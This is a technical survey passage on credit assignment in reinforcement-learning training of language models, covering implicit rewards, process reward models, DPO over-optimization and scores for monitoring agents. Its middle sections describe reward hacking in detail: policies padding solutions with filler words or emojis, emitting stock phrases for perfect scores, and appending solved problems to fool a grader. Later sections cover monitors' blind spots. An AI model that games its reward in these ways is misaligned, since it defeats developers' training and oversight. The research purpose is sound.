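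*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) uses the log-ratio directly as a token's advantage. To get the target policy, it multiplies the old policy's probability for each token by exp(log-ratio / beta), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose beta is 1 and a token has a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and 0.6 under the DPO-trained one. Starting from the reference model, one round of training moves the probability to 0.6. If each round starts from the result of the last, the probability is 0.69 after two rounds and 0.98 after ten. Repeated training therefore exaggerates the changes DPO made to the reference model's probabilities, including mistaken changes to individual tokens.

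Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards (PRIME), which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, updates the implicit reward model during training. According to a later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and a checker marks each final answer. The implicit reward model then learns from these marks with the cross-entropy loss. Each token's credit combines the log-ratios from that token onwards with the checked outcome, after subtracting the average for the other responses to the same prompt.

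The identity from Yuan and colleagues implies that, without discounting, the log-ratios from a token to the end of the response sum to the implicit score of the whole response minus the running total before that token. The running total doesn't depend on the token that comes next, so subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient. PRIME's token rewards therefore push the policy, on average, in the same direction as one implicit score per response would. They can still reduce noise if the running total predicts the final score well, and frequent updates should help maintain its accuracy.

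### More accurate values

PPO's lambda setting controls how much a token's credit relies on the value model. At lambda = 1, the setting in Nikulkov's experiments, errors in the value model only add noise. At lambda = 0, the credit is V(next) − V(now), the token's estimated advantage. This removes the noise from later tokens, but training then depends heavily on the value model's accuracy.

In November 2026, *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* reported a value model accurate enough to use with lambda = 0. To judge a partial response, the model also takes as input other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, which suggest what a correct answer looks like and where the policy tends to go wrong. This context must exclude the response being judged, because a model given that response's outcome would predict it at every token, making every advantage zero.

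The researchers compared the model's predictions with the results of eight fresh completions from each of nine points in 16 responses. In the middle third of the responses, the squared error was 0.29 for an ordinary value model and 0.12 for the new one. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, so the ordinary model did worse than a constant guess.

They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,024 responses to mathematical problems. The table gives accuracy in percent on four benchmarks.

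| Training method | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| PPO, ordinary values, lambda = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 83.8 |
| PPO, ordinary values, lambda = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
| PPO, in-context values, lambda = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| PPO, in-context values, lambda = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 86.9 |

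The gain came from the policy's own advantage, which Setlur and colleagues argue adds nothing. But their argument is about the average gradient, and the gradient from only 1,024 responses can be far from that average. The new method also had access to more data than GRPO, because its value model had learned from a large set of earlier responses. That doesn't explain the result by itself, since imitating the correct responses in that set reached only 13.0% on AIME 2025. The experiment used one small model and kept its value model fixed, so it isn't clear whether the values would stay accurate over a long training run.

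*Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own log-ratios instead of a value model. This works because the best policy's log-ratio for an unfinished response equals its soft value, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. The method samples a group of responses and cuts them all at the same random point. It then trains the policy so that each opening's share of the group's probability ratios matches the full response's share of exp(reward / beta). Using shares within the group cancels the constant.

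Choi and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this loss, which weights each response by exp(reward / beta), recovers the soft values up to a constant. The version they ran divides these weights by the group's total for stability, which changes the target. In the two-token example with beta = 1, suppose a group has one response that begins with *a* and one that begins with *b*. Before the division, the average weights are 4.195 for *a* and 2.718 for *b*, and their logarithms differ by 0.434, the same as the difference between the soft values. After the division, the response that begins with *a* has a share of 0.731 if it ends in *c* and 0.269 if it ends in *d*. The average is 0.5, so *a* no longer looks better than *b*. Larger groups reduce this distortion because their totals vary less.

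With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, the method scored 62.5% on AMC 2023 and 30.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 60.0% and 26.6% for GRPO, a difference of one problem on each test. A comparison with a variant that treats the whole response as one step is more informative. Across three writing tasks and two models, scoring the openings gave a higher reward than this variant in five of six cases. The largest gain was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model acting as a helpful assistant, which scored 3.37, compared with 2.56 for the variant and 2.01 for GRPO. These scores are the best of three runs and come from a reward model, so they can rise without the writing getting better.

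When a model acts as an agent, separate attempts at a task often reach the same state. In *Back to the Definition*, Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) merge identical or very similar states into a graph. They work backwards from the final outcomes to estimate the value of each state, then credit each step with the change in value. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way completed 97.4% of the household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, compared with 72.8% after GRPO. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded 82.3% of the time, compared with 56.8% after GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were 21 points in ALFWorld and 17 in WebShop.

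Yao and colleagues attribute these gains to following the definition of the advantage faithfully. Their tests suggest that the scale of the credit matters too. When they stopped rescaling the advantages at each state in a simpler version of the method, its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 96.1% to 71.3%, slightly below GRPO. On WebShop it fell to 72.9%, still well above GRPO.

### The case for outcomes alone

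Training on outcomes already works well without any of these methods. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, learned to reason well from outcome rewards without step labels. Such training may even teach a model to judge steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes work by Feng and colleagues in which language models developed that ability during reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues suspect that any remaining gap between training on outcomes and training on step labels comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

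Training on outcomes alone should succeed, as it has, if outcomes give the right credit on average and developers can generate enough responses for the noise to cancel. Step-level credit should then matter most when responses are scarce or successes are rare, and the evidence mostly fits. Its gains over GRPO were large with 1,024 responses and in the agent tasks, but small in Choi's mathematics experiments.

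Most of these results measure how fast a model learns, and faster learning doesn't imply a better final model. The strongest evidence for a lasting difference comes from problems that Setlur's fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model couldn't solve in 256 attempts. The model solved substantially more of them after training with the combined score than after training on outcomes.

Assigning credit to each step can also take a lot of computation. Process advantage verifiers and in-context value models need many extra responses before the policy's training begins, and a developer could use that computation for more outcome training instead. Yao's graph avoids most of this extra computation by reusing the responses that training already produces, and it took 0.43% of the training time. But it depends on different attempts passing through the same states, which happens often in a simulated kitchen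 but rarely in a long proof.

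## How does the reading change reward hacking?

Reading a score correctly prevents only the reward hacking that comes from using the score as the wrong quantity. For example, if a training program adds up forecasts of future reward as if they were rewards, a policy can exploit the total even when each forecast is accurate. If the score doesn't match what people want, a policy can exploit the mismatch however developers interpret the score.

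### Scores that are wrong

The standard demonstration of a wrong score is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human annotators, trained a second reward model on its labels, and then optimised against the second model. They found that optimising the second model's score too far can lower the gold-standard score. Calling the second model's output a value or an advantage wouldn't prevent this, because the scores themselves are wrong.

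The KL penalty limits the damage from scoring errors, but the best policy under the penalty depends on exp(score / beta), which magnifies those errors. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes this point about flawed reasoning steps that score too highly. With beta = 0.1, overrating a step by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored step by exp(5), or about 148.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) criticises DPO and RLHF for maximising the learned reward as if it were exact. It proposes pessimism, which means preferring a response whose reward is well supported over one whose reward looks higher but is less certain.

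### A sound score in the wrong place

Suppose a process reward model's score after each step equals the policy's chance of reaching the right answer, which is 0.4 before the first step. One solution takes three steps, and another is the same solution with two useless steps added and one useful step split in half.

| | Three-step solution | Six-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Value after each step | 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 |
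| Sum of the values | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Change at each step | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Sum of the changes | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Every value is correct, yet a policy that maximises their sum will learn to pad. It could even stop trying to solve the problem, since ten useless steps at 0.4 add up to 4. As in the counterexample with two plans, the sum counts the same expected success again at every step. (The agent that walks in loops to collect a constant added to its advantages exploits a similar mistake.)

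The changes in value between steps are advantages, so a useless step gets no reward and the total is the last value minus the first. This protects against hacking only if the values are accurate. If the first value is 0.4 and the process reward model gives 1.0 to a wrong ending, the wrong solution gets the full 0.6. A developer can prevent this by replacing the last value with a check of the final answer. Errors in the intermediate values then cancel out of the total, which is why potential-based shaping works with any potential.

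Changes in the score cancel only if the program adds them up. Some programs credit each step only with its own change. If the phrase "Let me double-check" wrongly raises the score by 0.05, such a program reinforces the phrase wherever it appears, even when the score drops back at the next step.

### What happened when researchers added up step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this padding. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward for a correct final answer plus a process reward model's score for every step. The process reward model was trained on hard labels, with eight continuations per step.

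The solutions filled up with short, pointless steps, some just a single word or an emoji. One solution had a return of 146. The process reward model correctly gave low scores to filler such as "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13), but these scores were still above zero, so every extra step raised the total.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero:

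clipped reward = min(score − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 0.7, the three-step solution in the example gets −0.2 and the six-step solution gets −0.7, so padding now costs something.

The other remedy, called Delta, rewards a step with its own score minus the next step's score. The next-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. The rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's score plus the reward for a correct answer, so later steps can't inflate the total.

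Delta subtracts in the opposite order from the changes in the table. It isn't potential-based shaping, because a step's reward depends on what the policy writes next. In effect, it credits each step with its Q-value once. PPO then subtracts the return expected before the step, leaving something close to an advantage.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9 |
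| Correct answers | 30.6 |
| Correct answers and raw step scores, after one of five epochs | 11.2 |
| Correct answers and clipped scores | 30.3 |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7 |
| Correct answers, clipping and Delta | 31.4 |

The remedies removed the harm but gave little further benefit. On five other models, using both remedies changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.7 points compared with using only the reward for correct answers.

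Simpler corrections for length were less reliable. Gao and colleagues found that dividing the total by the number of steps, or subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, could still give a higher score to a solution that repeated its last sentence enough times. In the example, writing the final step four times raises the three-step solution's average from 0.73 to 0.87.

### Taking the minimum instead

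*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of step scores with the lowest step score. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. The paper's process reward model was trained on human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, so its scores measure correctness. The minimum suits such scores because one wrong step can ruin an otherwise good solution.

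Taking the minimum suits Q-values less well. Both solutions in the example have a minimum of 0.5, the value after their first step, so the minimum does not reflect any later progress.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, training on summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by update 80. Training on the minimum score stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and its best checkpoint reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers. Training on the minimum score also needed about 30% as many updates as training on checked answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

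Reward hacking still began at update 270, when the policy started to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing and received high scores. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect the lack of a solution after it. Taking the minimum over steps also encourages brevity, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

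Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of this gain came from AMC 2023, a test with only 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose by about half a point. The combination also beat checked answers alone on two other base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and those gains were spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

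Answer checks can also accept bad responses. In a run that doubled the weight of the step scores, some long, repetitive responses passed the check, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Each formula has its own exploit

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a process reward model that writes out its verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. They tried several ways of turning these verdicts into rewards, and the policy found a different exploit for each:

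- When the share of correct steps made up 40% of the reward, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. One mistake among four steps gives a share of 75%, but one among twenty gives 95%.
- When the program divided each step's score by the number of steps, the policy wrote its whole solution as a single step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they subtracted a baseline that penalised responses with more steps.
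- When the program didn't enforce a format, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The process reward model judged the appended problem and gave full marks.

A developer can remove the first two exploits by changing the formula that causes them. The appended problem works because a verdict is wrong, so changing how the program combines the step verdicts wouldn't help, but requiring a strict format did.

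A reward based only on the final verdict, with format checks, gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 38% for training on known answers. Adding the share of correct steps to the reward gave the worst result of the four designs. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists similar exploits in other work. It also lists correct answers reached through wrong reasoning, which a check of the final answer would reward.

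### The right formula with a wrong score

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) turned the step scores of two process reward models into rewards, using a different formula for each. A 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model predicts success, so they used its score for the last step. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Zhang and colleagues is designed to find the first error, so they used its lowest step score. They then trained a small Qwen policy on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with these scores as the only reward.

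Under the Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The researchers then had the policy's solutions to new problems rephrased, without changing the mathematics, to find out what it had learned. Rephrasing lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training came from wording. The rest of the gain survived rephrasing, but accuracy was too low for better mathematics to explain most of it.

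When trained with the Qwen process reward model, the policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Within 100 updates, it was getting perfect scores with zero accuracy. The sentence contains no error, so the scores were correct by the reward model's standard. However, the training program treated a judgement that there were no errors so far as a judgement that the problem was solved.

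The experiment was a harsh test because the policy was a small general-purpose model that could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little chance of earning reward without hacking. A stronger policy might have hacked the scores less, or later.

### Measuring progress by sampling

A developer can use sampling instead of a learned process reward model. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) stops a solution at several points, has the policy give a final answer from each, and uses the share of correct answers as the value. Persuasive wording can't raise this value unless it leads to more correct answers.

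Ai and colleagues start from an earlier method, MRT, which gives each step a progress bonus equal to the final outcome minus the value before the step. They object that a policy could earn larger bonuses by making a mistake and then recovering. Whether this works depends on how the program uses the bonus. Suppose success counts as a final outcome of 1, a direct solution passes through values of 0.4 and 0.7, and a successful detour passes through 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. If the program adds up the bonuses as rewards, the direct route earns 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the detour earns 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.8.

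The bonus would encourage setbacks if it were used as a reward, but MRT uses it as part of a step's advantage, where it discourages them. A step that lowers the value from 0.4 to 0.1 leads to success only 10% of the time, so its average bonus is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3.

SHAPE gives each step the following credit:

outcome + 0.3 × (discount × value after the step − value before the step)

The discount falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the step gets longer. Padding is therefore penalised: a long step that leaves the value at 0.8 changes the bracket by 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. Because the discount varies, this is no longer exact shaping, and the best policy may change. Ai and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want shorter solutions. Across three models, average accuracy was 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than with GRPO, and responses used 23% to 32% fewer tokens.

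*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the process reward model but uses it only to find the first error in a wrong solution. The method adds a single partial reward for the correct steps before the error, which doesn't grow with the number of steps. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% began with at least one correct step. A policy might still gain by writing safe preliminary steps, because more tokens receive the partial reward when the correct opening is longer.

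### Searching for likely text

A DPO-trained model has no separate score to add up, but a program can still search for text that the model considers likely. Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q* that, for the best policy, this is also a search for high reward. Imagine a program that ranks unfinished responses by

rewards so far + beta × log ref(text so far) + soft value of what remains

Each token's reward equals its log-ratio plus V(now) − V(next). Substituting this into the formula cancels the intermediate values and leaves

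V(prompt) + beta × log p*(text so far)

V(prompt) is the same for every response to the prompt, so ranking the responses by likelihood gives the same order. In the two-token example with beta = 1, both formulas give 0.741 for *a*. The search also uses the forecast correctly, because it adds one forecast to the rewards already earned instead of summing many.

This formula can't correct errors in what the model has learned. When Rafailov and colleagues ran beam search on DPO models, keeping five candidate texts improved the summaries, but keeping more made them extremely long. The win rate then fell, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer answers. The researchers interpret this as over-optimization, in which a more thorough search finds texts that the implicit reward overrates. The search method may be partly responsible, because many implementations of beam search divide the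 log-probability by the text's length, which favours long answers.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO complicates the usual definition of reward hacking, in which a score rises while quality falls. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, a policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty, so DPO has no independent score to compare with quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) instead measured quality against the KL divergence from the reference model.

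"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. The experiments used language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of beta, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO.

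The win rates roughly followed a formula from the work on explicit reward models:

win rate = d × (a − b × log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants a and b come from fitting the data. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the shared formula is weak evidence that the two kinds of training fail for the same reason.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a cause specific to direct training. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model, and annotators split evenly between the first two. The DPO loss is lowest when those two have equal probabilities. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 therefore fit the data as well as 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, even though nobody judged the third response. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

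An explicit reward model may also give too much reward to responses that nobody judged, but the policy has to sample those responses before training can reinforce them. DPO can make them more likely without sampling them.

Over-optimization is hard to predict from the usual measurements. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had no clear relationship with the win rate. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues more generally that correcting one bias redirects the optimization towards others.

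These experiments used small models and a single pass through fixed data. Later work disagrees about how serious the problem is. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO learns the wrong reward even from unlimited comparisons. The network is too limited to represent the right policy, so the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

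*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no consistent sign of hacking on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness after several rounds of DPO in which the researchers improved the responses between rounds. Repeating DPO on unchanged data gave worse results. Stable scores on those tests can't rule out subtler problems, such as a preference for flattery.

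*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on fixed data makes reward hacking worse when a reasoning model later trains on its own new responses. Conservative training here means using a larger beta, which keeps the whole policy close to the reference model. Pessimism about uncertain rewards is more selective, so the argument may not apply to it.

### Values that go out of date

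Even an exact value can become misleading as the policy changes, because it describes one continuation policy. Suppose the starting policy solves a type of problem 40% of the time when it guesses a formula and 20% of the time when it derives one, because its algebra is poor. A developer records these values and freezes them as scores. Training then improves the policy's algebra, and derivations now succeed 90% of the time. If the frozen scores determine the credit for each step, training pushes the policy back towards guessing, which doubles its score but lowers its success rate.

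The harm is limited if the old Q-values are exact. A standard result in reinforcement learning shows that a policy that always takes the step with the highest old Q-value does at least as well as the old policy. But a policy that has already improved on the old one can lose those gains.

Such a loss would resemble a result in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025). The researchers trained a process reward model on 10,000 attempts by the starting policy, then used it to train that policy. On held-out tasks, the process reward kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. They suggest two causes, the policy's drift from the data and the small number of attempts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of outdated values. Their method trains a new process reward model on each new policy's attempts.

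Explicit reward models also become less reliable as the policy changes, but for a different reason. The policy starts to write responses unlike those in the training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chat. For a value model, reweighting unfinished texts would not be enough, because its labels also depend on how the old policy continued them.

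*A Survey of Process Reward Models* recommends testing process reward models on text from the current policy and updating them during training, because high accuracy on a fixed benchmark doesn't guarantee good guidance. But in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simple updates during reinforcement learning reduced an implicit value model's accuracy almost to chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen model. Balancing the updates prevented this and, with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, raised the policy's average score from 15.4 to 16.7.

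## What can these scores reveal to someone monitoring a model?

A value estimates how likely a run is to end well, an advantage measures how a step compares with the alternatives, and a reward is a score for the step itself. A monitor who confuses them can blame the wrong step or miss a failing run. In theory, the log-ratio between a model trained by reinforcement learning and its reference model is an advantage. Researchers have used it to help pick out successful runs, but it reflects whatever training favoured, including behaviour that exploits a flawed reward.

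### One run, three questions

Suppose an agent has to move a shop's order records to a new server. It starts copying without making a backup, and then the old disk happens to fail. The agent reconstructs some of the records from emailed receipts, but the move fails anyway.

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts copying without a backup | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
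| Recovers records from receipts | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |

An alarm set to go off when the chance of success falls below 0.5 would miss the careless step and go off during the sensible one. Such an alarm is useful for deciding when a person should take over, but not for finding the agent's mistake. A monitor who reads the advantage as a forecast would think the run was going well during the recovery, when it still had an 85% chance of failing. The fall from 0.85 to 0.05 between the two steps was bad luck, so it doesn't count against either step.

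Neither number reflects conduct that doesn't affect the outcome. If the agent also read customers' private messages while looking for receipts, its chance of success might stay the same. The advantage would reflect this only if the reward penalized it.

### Scoring agents with the log-ratio

Oh and colleagues tested the log-ratio, which they call "progress advantage", on released models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. The score needs no labels or extra training, only the probabilities that the trained model and its reference model assign to the text of a run.

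In the first experiment, an agent attempted each task eight times, and one attempt was chosen using a score. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the chosen attempt succeeded, averaged over four benchmarks of tool use, online shopping and customer service.

| Method of choosing | Gemma 4, 4B | Qwen3.5, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Best trained reward model | 33.6 | 54.9 |
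| Best score based on the model's confidence | 31.4 | 55.8 |
| Log-ratio | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Choosing by log-ratio beat choosing at random for both models on every benchmark, but most of the gain came from two benchmarks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it raised Qwen3.5's success rate from 26.4% to 42.0%. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation, it raised Gemma's from 34.5% to 48.0%. On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, Gemma did better with a single attempt using its most probable tokens (48.5%) than by choosing among eight varied attempts (43.3%).

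The trained reward models in the table were built using chat or mathematical reasoning data, not agent tasks. The log-ratio beat a reward model trained on WebShop itself by only two tasks out of 100.

The second experiment used the log-ratio to predict whether a run would succeed. Its accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the airline tasks, the log-ratio's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.87 across the four models, compared with 0.52 to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, the log-ratio's AUROC was 0.66 to 0.72, and the judge did much better on three of the four models, with 0.85 to 0.90.

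There were only 50 airline tasks, and Qwen3-14B solved six. The 95% confidence interval for its AUROC ran from 0.44 to 0.96 in a resampling test. Oh and colleagues therefore don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

An advantage also isn't quite the right quantity for this prediction, because it leaves out how hard the task was. That doesn't matter when comparing eight attempts at the same task, but the second experiment compared runs on different tasks. A high AUROC there suggests either that mistakes caused most of the failures or that the score also contains information about difficulty. On the airline tasks, the scores of successful and failed runs differed from the first steps, which fits either explanation.

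The third experiment, finding the step where a run went wrong, is closer to what an advantage should be good for. The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with its earliest decisive error. Oh and colleagues predicted that the error was the step with the lowest score. This method was more accurate than the general-purpose reward models, and on one of the benchmark's two parts it came close to AgenTracer, a model trained to find such errors.

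### How much of this does the theory explain?

In theory, a step's advantage is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Oh and colleagues instead tried 25 ways of combining token scores into step scores and step scores into a score for the run, and reported the best for each setting. The best predictor of success on airline tasks was the highest token score in each step, averaged over the run. On retail tasks, it was the lowest token score in the final step. Neither method computes the advantage of a step or a run, so their success only weakly supports the theory.

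Choosing the method after seeing the results also inflates the score. When the researchers used one method for all tasks of the same type, the log-ratio still ranked first of eight methods for choosing among attempts, but second to the Claude judge for predicting success. They used the same test results to choose even these fixed methods.

Much of the log-ratio's power to predict success was available from either model alone. With the best of the 25 methods in each setting, the log-ratio had an average AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.695 for the reference model's log-probabilities and 0.679 for the trained model's.

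For three of the four model families, the public reference is a base model, so the log-ratio reflects all the training between the two releases, including learning to follow instructions and use a chat format. Only the Olmo pair isolates the final stage of reinforcement learning. Its AUROC of 0.80 on airline tasks was within the range of the other families, but its 0.66 on retail tasks was slightly below their 0.68 to 0.72. These results don't establish how much the earlier training contributes to the other families' scores.

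Oh and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on two puzzle games, so they knew the true reference. For each of 64 new puzzles, they sampled 128 attempts and used the log-ratio to choose one. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable effects, this method selected a successful attempt every time. With an earlier base model as the reference, it beat random choice by only 4.1 points. Using the average of the base and trained models' weights as the reference recovered about 60% of the difference.

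In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, all three references did better than random choice by similar amounts but fell far short of perfect choice. The theory predicts such a shortfall, because a log-ratio leaves out the luck in how moves turn out. This is the best evidence that the log-ratio behaves like an advantage, though it comes from one small model tested on the same games it was trained on.

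*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that the log-ratio was worse than random choice at guiding mathematical reasoning. At each paragraph of a solution, a program generated four possible continuations and kept the one with the highest score. Averaged over three models, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 63.5% with the log-ratio and 66.1% with random choice. A developer can't assume that the log-ratio of a public pair will work on a new task without testing it.

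### Better runs without better steps

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to choose good actions than its base model. They put a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and its GRPO-trained version in the same situations, sampled 16 actions from each, and compared the average quality. In FrozenLake, they could compute each action's exact Q-value under optimal play. In DeepCoder-MT, a programming task with repeated attempts, they used the share of tests that the code passed.

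| Situations | Trained model better, FrozenLake | Trained model better, DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from both models' runs | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Just after an inserted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |

The trained model recovered from mistakes better and performed better later in a run, but it did not choose better steps in general. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

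In any situation, the trained model's log-ratio, averaged over its own choices, is a KL divergence, which is never negative. A monitor who reads log-ratios as step quality will therefore conclude that the model's steps are progress on average, even when the base model would have chosen better ones.

The two measurements could both be right if they assume different continuations. A small detour looks bad under optimal play but may suit an agent that is good at recovering. After the same inserted errors in FrozenLake, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time and the base model 38.6%, so the same position had a different value for each. Alternatively, the trained model may be far from optimal, in which case its log-ratios aren't the advantages for the reward its developers used.

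Zhu and colleagues also added up log-ratios over successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The total was about 228 for the trained model's runs and 26 for the base model's. In theory, if the environment is predictable and rewards are between 0 and 1, the totals for two successful runs can differ by at most 1/beta, so a gap of 202 requires a beta below 0.005. If beta is larger, the totals must partly reflect which model wrote the text. A monitor should therefore be careful when comparing totals for runs by different models.

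The trained agents also needed time to recover from mistakes in order to outperform the base model. With a quarter of the usual number of turns, the trained model solved 28.7% of FrozenLake games within eight attempts, compared with 30.3% for the base model. With all the turns, it solved 72.4%, compared with 61.6%. Varying the number of allowed turns during training raised the trained model's results to 37.6% with a quarter of the turns and 73.5% with all of them. An agent that succeeds by correcting its mistakes needs closer monitoring when its actions are irreversible, because its overall success rate can be high even if its first step is often wrong.

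### Value signals inside the model

A monitor with access to a model's internal activations can look for a value there instead of inferring one from probabilities. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) searched for such a signal in Qwen3-8B using 300 artificial conversations. In each, an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and a user replies with +1 or −1. Once the assistant has discovered the rule, its prospects improve at the point in the next paragraph where it satisfies the rule. The researchers averaged the activations after that point and subtracted the average before it. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space, the value axis.

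On 25 rules not used to build the axis, the axis distinguished text before that point from text after it with an AUROC above 0.95. It also carried over to other tasks. On competition mathematics, activations along the axis were higher when the model was confident in its answer, and dropped just before the model wrote phrases such as "Wait" and changed course. On programming problems, correct code scored higher than code with shuffled lines, but the difference was smaller for realistic bugs.

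Jiang and colleagues tested for a causal effect by adding the direction to the model's activations while it worked, a technique called steering. Steering towards high value made the model less likely to backtrack and more likely to say its answer would be correct. The same steering made the model less likely to say "yes" when asked whether its answer would be *incorrect*, so the direction doesn't simply encourage agreement.

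These tests mostly show a link to the model's confidence, which can differ from its real chance of success. A further experiment shows how training can separate confidence from success. The researchers used DPO to train 50 copies of the model to prefer one word each, such as "grapefruit". When a copy used its preferred word in ordinary sentences, it moved up the value axis about 25 times as much as it did for control words. When the prompt asked for variable names containing the preferred word, the copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as they did when steered towards high value. Control words had little effect, and copies trained to avoid a word did the opposite.

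If a flawed reward favours a habit that doesn't affect whether a program works, such as a way of naming variables, a model might register that habit as a sign of success. The axis would then be unreliable for predicting failure but useful for finding out what training rewarded. Jiang and colleagues suggest using it to measure a model's goals, but they mostly studied one model and warn that the axis may include quirks of the artificial conversations.

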